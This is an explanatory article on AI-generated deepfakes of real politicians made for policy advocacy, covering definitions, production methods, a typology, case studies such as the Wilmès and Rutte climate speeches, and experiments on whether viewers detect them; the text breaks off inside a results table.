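# AI-generated depictions of real politicians in policy advocacy

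## What counts as an AI-generated depiction of a politician made for advocacy?

On 14 April 2020, during Belgium's Covid-19 lockdown, the Belgian branch of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion published a video in which Prime Minister Sophie Wilmès appeared to hand the planning of the country's recovery to a citizens' assembly. Wilmès never gave that speech. The activists wrote it and announced it as a "fictional video speech" in their press release, *Extinction Rebellion starts new series of actions* (2020).

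The video is an early case of an AI-generated depiction of a politician made for advocacy. Such a depiction is a deepfake, meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Its maker is an advocate, a person or group that wants to promote a policy or cause, whether or not the depicted politician supports it.

Roth and Gotsis (2026) note in *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, a paper for the parliament of New South Wales, Australia, that researchers have not agreed on a single definition of deepfake. They too require that AI made the material and that the event did not happen, but they also count clips in which people who are not politicians voice a political view, such as the fake Taylor Swift fans who appeared to support Donald Trump. Advocacy of the Belgian kind needs a real politician because it borrows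 that person's authority. Forgeries that need only simple editing, such as copy and paste, are called cheapfakes. They raise some of the same questions but can hardly give a leader a fluent new speech.

Issue advocacy is communication meant to influence a policy or law rather than the election or defeat of a candidate. The Wilmès speech fits, since its makers wanted a citizens' assembly and did not ask for votes. Other cases are harder to classify because the leader with power over a policy is often also a candidate. The distinction matters legally because some deepfake laws apply only within an election window, the period before a vote. In March 2026, for instance, New South Wales banned the publication of deepfakes during election periods.

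### How the videos are made

The Belgian activists altered footage of an address about the coronavirus that Wilmès had given to the nation, according to The Brussels Times' *XR Belgium posts deepfake of Belgian premier linking Covid-19 with climate crisis* (2020). In this method, called lip-syncing, the maker writes a script, produces audio of it in a synthetic or an impersonator's voice, and runs software that redraws the mouth in each frame to match the new audio. The result is credible because the room, the flag, the clothes and most of the face are authentic, though a viewer who remembers the original broadcast may notice the change.

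A depiction can also be audio only. A voice clone is a synthetic voice that can speak any text. Software creates it by learning the pitch, timbre and rhythm of a real person's voice from recordings, and politicians have hours of clean recordings in public. Audio alone gives listeners fewer clues that it is fake. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how its coders examine fakes, and the giveaways it names, extra fingers and blurred faces, are both visual.

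In fully generated video, a model produces every frame, and often the voice, instead of altering footage of a real event. The maker supplies a written description, usually with pictures of the politician for the likeness. Briefly's *They feel true* quotes Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation Witness, as saying it is "trivially easy" to put real individuals into realistic scenes. Roth and Gotsis list other techniques, including placing a politician's face on another person's body and animating a politician's image with an actor's movements. All these techniques let the maker choose what the politician appears to say.

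### Maker, consent, words and belief

Arguments about these videos often mix up four separate questions: who made the video, whether the politician agreed to it, whether the words are genuine, and whether viewers are meant to believe it.

A climate group made the Wilmès speech, but parties and legislators make deepfakes too. David Pocock, an Australian senator, made deepfakes of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and the opposition leader Peter Dutton to show how easily anyone could make them and to call for a ban. The person who makes a clip is not always the person who spreads it, so Walker and colleagues record each item's source separately from its sharer.

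Consent is a separate question, since some politicians commission AI depictions of themselves. Roth and Gotsis cite a British member of parliament who turned himself into a chatbot. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes realistic deepfakes that Andrew Cuomo's team released during the 2025 New York mayoral race, which showed him doing various jobs around the city. Cuomo had consented, but viewers who took the scenes for real were as mistaken as if a stranger had made them. Wilmès had no comparable say. The activists sent her the text on the morning of publication as a speech they wanted her to give, and their release does not mention asking permission to use her face.

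An AI-generated video can use a politician's real words. In 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, released an ad showing James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, smiling and speaking to the camera in a video he never filmed, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact examined AI clips of Talarico reading out his posts on X and found that the posts were real but the readings were fabricated. Such a clip is still a deepfake because he did not say those words aloud, and its maker can change how listeners react to a real quotation by choosing the smile and tone. The Belgian video instead combined real footage with invented words.

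Outsiders can seldom establish directly whether a video's maker meant viewers to believe it. Coders for Walker and colleagues therefore record whether the person who shared the item presented it as real or as fake, which is easier to observe. The Belgian activists presented their video as fiction, at least to the press, and said they aimed to "expand our common imagination" by showing what a truthful government would sound like. People who saw the clip in a social media feed, without the press release, may have understood it differently.

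Disclosure is any statement by the maker that the material is AI-made or that the event did not happen. The press release was a disclosure. A label is a disclosure attached to the material, on screen or by the platform, so it is more likely to stay with each copy. Recognisability is whether an ordinary viewer can tell that the depiction is not an authentic record. Disclosure does not guarantee it, because viewers may scroll past the label on a realistic depiction of a speech. A depiction can also be recognisable without a label, as with the image of Trump as a Jedi that the White House shared.

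Satire is criticism or comment by exaggeration, imitation or ridicule, and parody is satire that imitates its target. A label doesn't make a deepfake satire, since a solemn, labelled speech about emissions may contain no mockery. An unlabelled caricature can still be satire. Roth and Gotsis mention two Australian deepfakes whose defenders called them satire because they were clearly marked as deepfakes. One showed the Queensland premier Annastacia Palaszczuk describing her state's "massive debt", and the other showed Dutton dancing in support of nuclear power plants. The Wilmès video is harder to classify because it imitates a prime minister's address to comment on what she had left unsaid, but doesn't exaggerate or joke.

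The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. An openly fictional speech could increase this advantage without deceiving anyone, if it gets the public used to the idea that any clip of a leader may be synthetic. Experiments could test whether this happens.

### The Walker typology and its figures

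In a November 2025 working paper, Christina Walker and her co-authors sorted political deepfakes into four types, based on whether they look realistic and whether they portray their subject positively or negatively. They then classified a sample of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election.

| | Realistic | Unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Glowfake, such as a powerful speech the politician never gave: 10.1% | Fanfake, such as the politician as a superhero: 43.5% |
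| **Negative** | Darkfake, such as a fabricated affair or an inflammatory remark: 11.6% | Foefake, such as an opponent as a film villain: 34.8% |

The two unrealistic types together make up 78.3% of the sample. Wack and colleagues argue that such images do not try to deceive and may work instead through humour, emotion and cultural reference. Their example is P'Nut, a pet squirrel with a following on Instagram. After animal control officers put the squirrel down, opponents of government overreach took up its death as a grievance. Several fanfakes used P'Nut to rally support for Trump, and their appeal did not depend on voters believing the squirrel had endorsed him. Newer AI tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce darkfakes, so the sample evidently includes some material made without generative AI.

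The percentages match counts of 7, 8, 24 and 30, which add up to only 69, so one item seems to have gone unclassified. Each of the realistic types has only seven or eight examples. Even if the 69 were a random sample, the true share of unrealistic deepfakes could be anywhere from about 67% to 86%.

The sample came from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker and colleagues founded at Purdue University to collect fakes that had become public, so it was not random. They began with news reports and English-language social media posts, followed links to further items, and coded each one by hand. They covered the United States first and initially left out audio without pictures, so voice clones were missing. The sample indicates which kinds of deepfake became notable, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of all political deepfakes that deceive. The direction of the error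 is hard to guess, because journalists report alarming fakes more readily than dull ones, which would overrepresent realistic fakes, but a convincing fake that nobody exposes never enters a database.

Other collections give some idea of what the 70 leave out. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2025) combined examples from the same database with others from fact-checkers and news alerts. It collected 231 deepfakes from May to December 2024, 24 of them audio. Fifty of the 231 appeared on a single day, 18 August, so the mix in any small sample may depend heavily on the dates it covers.

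A count of items does not show how much attention each one received. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports on a bulk scan of posts rather than a selection of significant ones. It also found that realistic fabrications were rare, and that most deepfakes reached only small audiences. But the realistic ones drew more engagement than most other political categories. The 21.7% of the American sample that could deceive may therefore have accounted for more than 21.7% of the attention. Neither study surveyed viewers about what they believed.

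The figures also cover 2024, when, according to PolitiFact, campaigns were still wary of generative AI. By May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had found 33 ads that campaigns or groups had generated or enhanced with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Nobody has yet sorted these ads into the four types.

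### How large the database is

Roth and Gotsis searched the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database on 20 April 2026 and found 2,201 political deepfakes, with incidents dating back to 2017. The database held 114 when it launched in January 2024. The growth reflects both the spread of the technology and the work of the coders, who began only in 2023 and have since added older cases. Much of the total is recent. By April 2026 the Purdue team had catalogued more than 1,000 English-language posts since the start of 2025, according to a Guardian figure repeated by Schonauer (2026) in *In Focus*.

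The 2,201 items exclude 135 that might be either deepfakes or cheapfakes, and 13 that were real. Someone had falsely called each of those 13 a deepfake, and these accusations were attempts to benefit from the liar's dividend.

The total is almost certainly too low. Coders include only items they judge socially or politically significant, and they miss cases outside the places they watch most closely. Roth and Gotsis found only one Australian entry. The Palaszczuk clip, the dancing Dutton and Pocock's two fakes were missing, although the Australian press had covered them all. Two of those three cases concerned a policy (nuclear power and a deepfake ban), so the count misses advocacy as well as campaigning. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, counted 453 political incidents in 2025 alone, but it collects cases by its own rules, so neither number can be used to check the other. Researchers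 at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics spent months trying to build a comprehensive database of AI in political communication, and they concluded in *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* that too little data exists for firm claims in either direction.

### Where advocacy falls in the grid

Wack and colleagues remark that some deepfakes "advocate for causes", but they don't report how many or give them a separate type. On their grid, the Wilmès speech is a glowfake because it looks like an ordinary address and presents the prime minister favorably. Roth and Gotsis, who restate the typology in plainer words for legislators, call this type "potentially deceptive and positive" and illustrate it with a powerful speech that the politician never delivered. The maker's good intentions do not change the classification. A Belgian who saw only a minute of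 the video could have concluded that the government had changed course.

Labels make depictions harder to classify. Wack and colleagues sort by realism alone, so a realistic speech with a caption across the screen is still a glowfake. Roth and Gotsis put clearly marked material under "not intending to deceive", alongside the superhero images. The first scheme is more useful for judging what may happen if someone crops out the caption and reposts the clip, and the second for judging how the maker behaved. The choice makes no difference for most memes, because an unrealistic image is recognisably fake and not meant to deceive. Advocates like those in the Belgian case, however, want a speech that is realistic enough for viewers to picture the policy as possible but that viewers know is fictional, a combination the grid does not account for.

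*Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews with 72 people in two places with especially heavy computational propaganda, has a grid that suits this case somewhat better. It classifies uses of AI as obvious or hidden, and as promotional or derogatory. A realistic speech with a prominent label could count as obvious and promotional, but someone still has to decide how prominent the label must be to make the use of AI obvious, and to whom it must be obvious.

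The other axis also fits advocacy badly, because "positive" describes the portrayal of the politician, while an advocate cares first about the policy. Wilmès comes off well in the speech, but a viewer who knows she never gave it may take it as criticism of her. A leader who opposes the policy could lose supporters over a portrayal that its makers consider flattering.

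## What have campaigners made, and how did audiences react?

The script determines what a viewer who believes the video gets wrong. Viewers who believed the Wilmès video were misled about government policy, whereas an American who believed a fake Vladimir Putin gloating over American elections would only have been wrong about how candid he is. The places where makers have disclosed that their videos are fake also vary widely, and some are easy to miss. None of the cases described here is a clone that the politician commissioned.

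### A leader gives the speech the campaigners want

The script that Extinction Rebellion wrote for Wilmès went well beyond a citizens' assembly. The Brussels Times reported that she appeared to call the coronavirus "an alarm bell we cannot ignore", link epidemics such as SARS and Ebola to the human destruction of nature, and admit that policymakers had failed to grasp how serious the ecological collapse was. The group posted the full text with scientific footnotes, so anyone could check the claims about epidemics. But the footnotes could not support the claim that mattered most in Belgian politics, that the prime minister accepted all this.

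Nearly 500 activists were ready to share the video. Extinction Rebellion Belgium reported in *The Prime Minister's speech by our Rebels* that the video had drawn more than 100,000 views, a record for the group's social media accounts. Even if each view came from a different Belgian, that would be less than 1% of the population. The group had contacted Prime Minister Wilmès, every party leader and the ministers for climate, health and the economy, but only the leaders of MR (Wilmès's party) and Groen (the Flemish greens) had answered by then.

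According to MediaConnect's *Deepfakes, a new threat to journalists?*, an article on a company blog, the activists took precautions such as indicating that the video was manipulated, yet several comments seemed to come from people who thought they were watching Wilmès herself. MediaConnect doesn't quote the comments or explain where the warning appeared. Such comments establish that some people took a video for real, but not what share did, because most viewers write nothing. Those who recognise the fake have little reason to say so, and those who believe it may share it or mention it to a neighbour without leaving any trace under the original post.

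The group soon compiled a video of activists reading the speech themselves, and remarked that the words gained even more weight "in the mouths of concerned citizens". If so, the group had less reason to use a deepfake of Wilmès, although the activists also credited the fictitious speech with reaching many more people than they usually did.

Eighteen months later, shortly before the Glasgow climate summit, the Dutch journalism platform De Correspondent made a similar speech for Prime Minister Mark Rutte. According to Carlebur's master's thesis, the Dutch news site NU.nl had covered it by 28 October 2021. De Correspondent's climate correspondent, Jelmer Mommers, wrote the text with two theatre makers. Remko Vrijdag, an actor who regularly impersonates Rutte on television, performed it, and the deepfake maker Bob de Jong turned him into "KlimaatRutte". The fake Rutte warns that the survival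 of the Netherlands is at stake and announces a package of laws. He says that pollution will cost more, that the government will share the burden fairly, borrow to pay for the transition and support business, and that the country will stop pursuing endless economic growth.

Mommers (2021), in *A "deep fake" Dutch Prime Minister delivers hard facts about the climate*, defended the method as the reverse of fake news because the makers presented facts in a form they openly called fake. The facts were selected, however, and the speech dwelt on a worst case in which the sea off the Dutch coast could rise more than two metres before the end of the century. Mommers acknowledged that this scenario was improbable but said its consequences would be enormous, and gave a range of 30 to 100 centimetres if ice loss does not accelerate. The speech also called for giving up the pursuit of growth, a political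 position that no climate report can settle. The real Rutte had recently told parliament that the Netherlands would be lost if such sea-level figures came true, which made the speech less far-fetched.

De Correspondent worked out its safeguards with the help of a lawyer:

- The team visibly changed the set. Behind KlimaatRutte stand paintings, books and objects about nature and climate that are absent when the real Rutte speaks from his office.
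- Towards the end of the speech KlimaatRutte states that he is not Mark Rutte.
- The credits identify the film as a deepfake.
- De Correspondent mentioned that this was not the real Rutte wherever it showed the video, and asked other media to do the same when they used excerpts.

Not all of these measures would survive copying. If someone reposted half a minute from the middle, only the altered room would remain, and viewers would have to know the real office to notice it. Mommers published the account on the same day as the video, so it doesn't cover reach or viewers' reactions. The editors who published an English translation admired the piece but were ambivalent about the tactic, and wondered what a convincing fake leader might provoke in an international crisis.

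Vrijdag's impression of Rutte has since caused confusion without any AI. In January 2026 an Instagram post showed him as Rutte, by then secretary general of NATO, celebrating Trump's repost of one of Rutte's messages. Miller (2026), in *Fact Check*, had to establish that the man was not Rutte and that the clip was not AI. If a broad comic impression can cause this confusion, a changed bookshelf behind a solemn speech probably does little on its own to alert viewers.

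Other makers have depicted an event they wanted to happen, or a public figure's change of heart. Murray's *AI 'deepfake' calls for Question Time 'Climate Showdown' election special* describes a satirical British video from the 2024 general election in which Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer debate the climate. Its makers wanted the BBC to hold such a debate. The artist Stephanie Lepp's series *Deep Reckonings*, which began in 2019, shows Trump admitting his lies and the Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh wrestling with how he responded to sexual allegations. In 2023 a German art collective made a fake speech by Chancellor Olaf Scholz, which led to a court case.

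Noorderlicht's *Deep Reckonings*, an exhibitor's description of Lepp's series, reports that survivors of sexual abuse by clergy listened to an earlier piece of hers and told her it comforted them, even though they knew it was fake. Such accounts are rare. Advocates who openly disclose that their depictions are fake hope for a similar response, but this report comes from the artist's side and concerns people with a strong personal reason to listen.

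### A disliked leader serves a cause

In May 2018, the Flemish social democratic party sp.a released a clip depicting Trump at a podium, urging Belgium to follow the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. The party's political director, Jan Cornillie, told Poynter (2018) that the idea was "to use a bad guy to promote a good cause". Viewers who objected to Trump's advice could sign the party's petition for stronger climate policy.

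Cornillie maintained that people had to be able to see that the video was fake. The lips and teeth were smudged, and near the end the fake Trump admits that he is not real, but the volume drops and the line is hard to hear. Several of the top commenters on Facebook and Twitter did not seem to realize that the video was fake, and the party replied to some of them to correct them. The video had more than 100,000 views by then. Those commenters may have been nearly all of the confused viewers, or only a few of thousands.

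Conner Rousseau, the party's head of social media, made the clip in a few hours with Adobe's After Effects, a conventional visual-effects program, so it may not count as a deepfake under a definition that requires AI. The smudged teeth were a safeguard only as long as the tools were poor, and a party that wanted the same effect today would have to add the flaws on purpose.

It is doubtful that the video helped the petition much. Cornillie reported a rise in visits to the petition page, but Best Practice AI, which collects AI case studies, reported only 900 of the 25,000 required signatures on 20 May 2018. That count predates Poynter's article by more than two weeks, and more people may have signed afterwards. Party staff had debated whether the video was ethical. Cornillie had no plans for another, because the joke depended on Trump's association with both fake news and the climate agreement.

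RepresentUs, an American nonprofit that campaigns against corruption, also cast disliked leaders, but gave them lines that the group endorsed. In its two videos from September 2020, Putin tells Americans that he has no need to interfere with their democracy because they are damaging it themselves, and the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un warns of manipulated voting districts and closed polling places. The disclosure was a tagline: "This footage isn't real, but the threat to democracy is." Viewers could check the claims about American voting districts and polling places regardless of who voiced them.

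*These deepfake videos of Putin and Kim have gone viral* (Kahn, 2020) describes how the advertising agency Mischief made the videos. The agency filmed actors with builds like those of the two leaders, used software to merge the leaders' faces with the actors' bodies and mouth movements, hired native Russian and Korean speakers for the voices, and finished the images with ordinary editing. Kim's video took more work because little footage of him exists. Bianca Guimaraes, one of the agency's creative directors, was somewhat reassured that convincing fakes were harder to make than experts had warned, but they have since become easier to make.

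Kahn mentions no viewer who took either video for real. The premise may have helped, since viewers would not expect a dictator to tell foreign voters how to protect their elections. After the release, the RepresentUs website had its two busiest days ever, helped by celebrities who shared the campaign. Fox News, CNN and MSNBC were due to show the videos in the Washington area after the first presidential debate, but all three withdrew at the last minute without giving a reason. The group calls itself nonpartisan, but its president, Joshua Lynn, acknowledged that Trump's attacks on postal voting were anathema to its views. Five weeks before a presidential election, a message about access to voting was hard to separate from the contest itself.

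### A fake leader makes the case for rules on fakes

Legislators have used deepfakes to argue that the law should restrict deepfakes. In early 2024 Brad Thomas, a Republican member of the Georgia House of Representatives, played his colleagues a deepfake recording in which the state senator Colton Moore and the activist Mallory Staples appeared to endorse his bill against political deepfakes. Both opposed the bill, according to GZERO Media's *Deepfake recordings make a point in Georgia*. Thomas said that his version cost about $50, and that one costing $1,000 would fool a listener's own mother.

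The committee then approved the bill by eight votes to one. Some members may have supported it already, so the vote is poor evidence that the recording persuaded anyone. The demonstration was unusually safe because the audience was in the room and Thomas told them what they had heard. Choosing Moore and Staples also helped him make his point, because listeners who knew their views had good reason to doubt the recording but could still hear how well the software imitated them.

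David Pocock took the same argument to the public in September 2024. In his two videos, AI-generated versions of Albanese and Dutton appear at press conferences and back a complete ban on gambling advertising. Pocock introduces each clip, then reveals afterwards that it is fake and that no law forbids making it. Barton reported in *Senator renews calls for AI ban in election campaigning* that Pocock also wanted a law on truth in political advertising. Pocock's petition had 778 signatures that Saturday.

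The Instagram caption followed the same order as the videos, opening with amazement at a "FULL GAMBLING AD BAN" before admitting that the announcement was fake. The demonstration depends on this delay, because viewers who know from the start that a clip is synthetic cannot discover how convincing it is. But someone who scrolled on before the reveal could have believed that both major parties had agreed to end gambling advertising, a policy unrelated to deepfakes. Neither Barton nor Curtis (2024), in *Government confirms no ban yet on AI deepfakes or false advertising*, mentions anyone who made that mistake.

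The stunt did not immediately change the government's position. Don Farrell, the minister responsible for electoral law, told Curtis that nothing in his planned election bill would deal specifically with deepfakes, and that the electoral commission was considering how to approach them.

### A voice clone turns the president's wife into a critic

In 2023 the filmmaker Kenneth Lurt released a video in which Jill Biden, then the first lady, appears to condemn her husband's support for airstrikes in Gaza. Lurt cloned her voice with ElevenLabs software, using recordings of her interviews and appearances, and laid the new speech over campaign footage, news reports and social media videos of suffering in Gaza. The video took him a week to make. He told VentureBeat (2023) that a first lady turning on her husband was "too juicy to look away" from, and that he wanted something absurd and cinematic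 enough to make people engage with what was happening in Gaza.

Jill Biden held no office, and her apparent authority came from her closeness to the president. That makes the fiction harder to detect than a false policy announcement. When a prime minister seems to announce a citizens' assembly, anyone can check whether the government has set one up. A spouse's private disagreement leaves no such record, and viewers may find it plausible because it would normally stay hidden. The pictures gave viewers few clues, since they were largely genuine and did not need to match her lip movements.

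Lurt's disclosure was also the weakest among these cases. He said he had left "breadcrumbs" for attentive viewers and compared his role to that of The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The Onion's readers usually know they are reading satire, but the clip had no comparable label when it spread between accounts. It had 230,000 views on X when VentureBeat wrote about it, and more than 1,500 upvotes in a Reddit forum devoted to advanced AI, where members were more likely than most people to suspect a clone. VentureBeat judged that the video could fool casual viewers but did not identify any who had believed it. Lurt did not claim to have resolved the problem. "I hold every concern, and every defense of it, at the same time," he said.

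### Real words in a synthetic performance

On 17 October 2025, in the third week of a US federal government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a 30-second AI-generated video of the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. In it, he repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins, and a narrator adds that Democrats love the shutdown. Schumer did say those words in an interview with the news site Punchbowl News, which published them only as text. He went on to explain that Democrats had prepared well in advance to make health care the focus of the dispute. Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* interpreted the remark to mean that his party's message was getting through.

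The committee's spokesperson, Joanna Rodriguez, told critics, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," and called the video a way for voters to see and hear them. Her defence covers only the words, but the committee also invented the repetition, the tone and, as an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) pointed out, the wide grin in the closing shot. Those additions carry the accusation that Schumer was enjoying other people's hardship. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) that the committee could have shown a picture of Schumer with the quotation over it, as campaigns often do.

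The video carried a small, transparent "AI GENERATED" mark in the bottom right corner, and on YouTube it also had a label warning of synthetic content. Farid thought the mark was too faint for people scrolling through their feeds to notice. Reporters at two right-leaning publications also objected to the video, though both had noticed the mark. Gizmodo's writer expected experienced internet users to see that it was not news footage, and counted only 364 reposts and 414 likes on X at the time. None of these accounts mentions a viewer who mistook the video for a real recording. Just before the shutdown, Trump had posted a far cruder fake in which Schumer says that nobody likes Democrats anymore, beside a colleague in a cartoonish sombrero. NPR described such earlier fakes as easy to spot.

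The Schumer video is a borderline case of issue advocacy. It concerned a dispute over government funding, and Schumer was not due to face voters until 2028, but a party's campaign arm made it to damage the other party. In 2026 American campaigners moved further from issue advocacy. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published six online ads over several days that used AI to mock James Talarico. One, which drew millions of views, shows him in a dress, singing about transgender children to a tune from *The Sound of Music*. Another shows him preaching in the street with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, described the figure as lifelike and the events as invented. In September his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released a video that turned Talarico's real support for LGBTQ+ equality into a fictional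 sermon, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026).

These ads attack a candidate by reversing the method used with Wilmès. Extinction Rebellion had her make a persuasive case for the group's own policy, whereas Talarico's opponents had him voice a policy they reject in its most ridiculous form. The ads can also mislead viewers in a different way. Hardly anyone will think that Talarico really sang in a dress, but some may conclude that he holds the views in the lyrics. His campaign evidently feared this. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad the campaign was running by October, in which Talarico walks among television sets playing the attacks and denies that he supports sex change surgery for children.

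Republicans have embraced AI-made ads, while Democrats have largely avoided them. One of Talarico's ads carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI." Shuham cites a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that campaigns spent more than $137 million on AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads in the 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in 2024.

### The main cases compared

A lack of reports in the last column is weak evidence that nobody was misled, because most of these accounts come from journalists or the makers, who could not question people who scrolled past.

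| Depiction | Maker and date | Disclosure | Known reach or response | Signs that viewers took it for real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump urges Belgium to leave the Paris agreement | sp.a, May 2018 | Spoken near the end, hard to hear | More than 100,000 views | Several top commenters |
| Wilmès links Covid-19 to the ecological crisis and promises a citizens' assembly | Extinction Rebellion Belgium, April 2020 | Press release, and an indication that the video was manipulated | More than 100,000 views | Several comments |
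| Putin and Kim tell Americans that they are ruining their own democracy | RepresentUs, September 2020 | Tagline | Two record days of website traffic | No reports |
| Rutte announces far-reaching climate laws | De Correspondent, October 2021 | Changed set, spoken denial, credits, notice at each showing | No figures | No reports |
| Jill Biden condemns her husband's policy on Gaza | Kenneth Lurt, 2023 | "Breadcrumbs" only | 230,000 views on X | No reports |
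| Two opponents endorse a deepfake bill | Brad Thomas, early 2024 | Thomas told his audience | Committee approved the bill 8 to 1 | No reports |
| Albanese and Dutton back a ban on gambling ads | David Pocock, September 2024 | Reveal later in the same video, and in the caption | 778 petition signatures on the day | No reports |
| Schumer grins over a genuine quotation | National Republican Senatorial Committee, October 2025 | Small on-screen mark, and a YouTube label | 364 reposts and 414 likes on X at first | No reports |

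## Do viewers take the speech for real, and does it change their opinions?

To estimate how many viewers take a fake speech for real, researchers have to show the same clip to a whole sample and question everyone. Their experiments measure whether viewers accept the footage as authentic, conclude that the politician holds the position, think better or worse of the politician, or come to favour the policy. People often conflate these outcomes when arguing about deepfakes, but any one can happen without the others. In several experiments, people who doubted a clip still thought less of the person in it.

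### Video against text and sound

Early experiments found little evidence that video is uniquely deceptive. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners, and tested them in autumn 2020 on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Participants looked through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some also came across an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or an impersonator's skit. The deception rates were 42% for the video, 44% for the audio and 42% for the text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

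If text convinces as many people as video does, a false press release about a minister's change of position might fool as large a share of its readers as a deepfake would of its viewers. But the researchers showed participants the scandal, whereas campaigners have to attract an audience. More people may choose to watch a fake speech than to read a press release, which this kind of experiment cannot measure.

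Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, found that pictures and sound help people detect fabricated speeches. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,215 participants, using 16 genuine speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden and 16 fakes made by changing the lip movements in footage of the two presidents. Participants saw or heard each speech in one of several formats and judged whether it was fabricated, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

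| Format | Correct when an actor imitated the voice (501 people) | Correct when software cloned the voice (1,006 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People could tell little from the words alone, and hearing the voice helped a great deal as long as it was an actor's. But the two groups differed in more than the voices they heard. The 501 people in one group knew that half the speeches were fake and learned after each answer whether they had been right, while the 1,006 in the other were told neither. A further experiment gives a fairer comparison because its 302 participants each saw fakes with both kinds of voice. They recognised 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a cloned one.

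Because people scrolling through a feed don't expect to be tested, Groh and colleagues showed 200 people the speeches in their last experiment and asked only what came to mind. Participants expressed suspicion after 32.4% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the genuine ones. For audio alone, the figures were 13.0% for cloned voices and 8.6% for authentic recordings. Some participants may have had doubts they did not write down. Still, an advocate who clones a voice, as Kenneth Lurt did with Jill Biden's, can expect few listeners to remark on it unprompted.

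### What newer generators changed

The software that Groh's team used works best on a person who faces the camera and is already speaking. Google's Veo 3 and similar models generate the whole scene instead. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 short clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Viewers took 57% of the text-to-video clips, which were made with Veo 3, for real, compared with 64% of the genuine clips.

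The same viewers detected 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, a method that would suit someone starting from a photograph of a politician. There were only six clips for each method, and each method relied mainly on a different program, so the gap may reflect the programs more than the methods.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on clips of everyday scenes, some made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, close to the 62% they had predicted on average, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in individual judgments also called more clips human-made and were more willing to share them with family or friends. This is a correlation, but it suggests that convincing fakes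 may spread mostly through people who don't doubt them.

Both experiments left out politicians and sound. The missing sound matters because the voice had been the best clue to the older fakes. Groh's participants scored 64% on silent, unsubtitled video, close to the 62.5% in the newer test, so the two scores do not establish a decline. Viewers watching a politician can compare the clip with a familiar face, which might help them.

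Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) accepted 26.68% of the manipulated clips as authentic, and 31.94% when the clip showed a widely recognised person, so familiarity with the person did not help them. They correctly identified 95.24% of human look-alikes. An actor who resembles a leader is apparently easier to detect than one whose face has been replaced with the leader's. The clips were silent and many came from an older public collection, so newer fakes of famous people may be even more convincing.

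Two announcements about a newer experiment with American voters report much higher rates of deception. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that a politically representative sample overwhelmingly failed to recognise synthetic videos. TechBuzz News (2026) puts the chance that a person would believe such a video at roughly 84%, even for people who consider themselves well informed about AI. Utah Valley University's project description (2026) adds that most participants in its earlier study, from autumn 2024, could not reliably tell real from manipulated media.

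The 42% figure from 2020 and the 84% figure from 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different fakes and asked different questions. But the results for cloned voices and Veo 3 also suggest an increase, so detection rates measured with older tools probably overstate how well viewers can spot fakes now.

### Would the politician say that?

Even when the footage looks real, viewers can doubt that the politician would say such a thing. *They would never say anything like this!* (2024) reports an experiment in which 829 people received either a politician's genuine speech or a version the researchers had forged to include a radical right-wing populist narrative. The gap between the forged words and reality was more likely to cause doubt than any technical flaw.

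Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, varied how far deepfakes departed from reality. In July 2022 they showed 601 Americans a video of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives. Some saw a genuine video and the rest one of three deepfakes made from the same footage. In the plausible deepfake she said that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, much as she had in real life. In the two implausible ones she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. The researchers asked participants for their thoughts on the video without mentioning truth or fakery, and then sorted the answers.

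| Response | Plausible speech | Implausible speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
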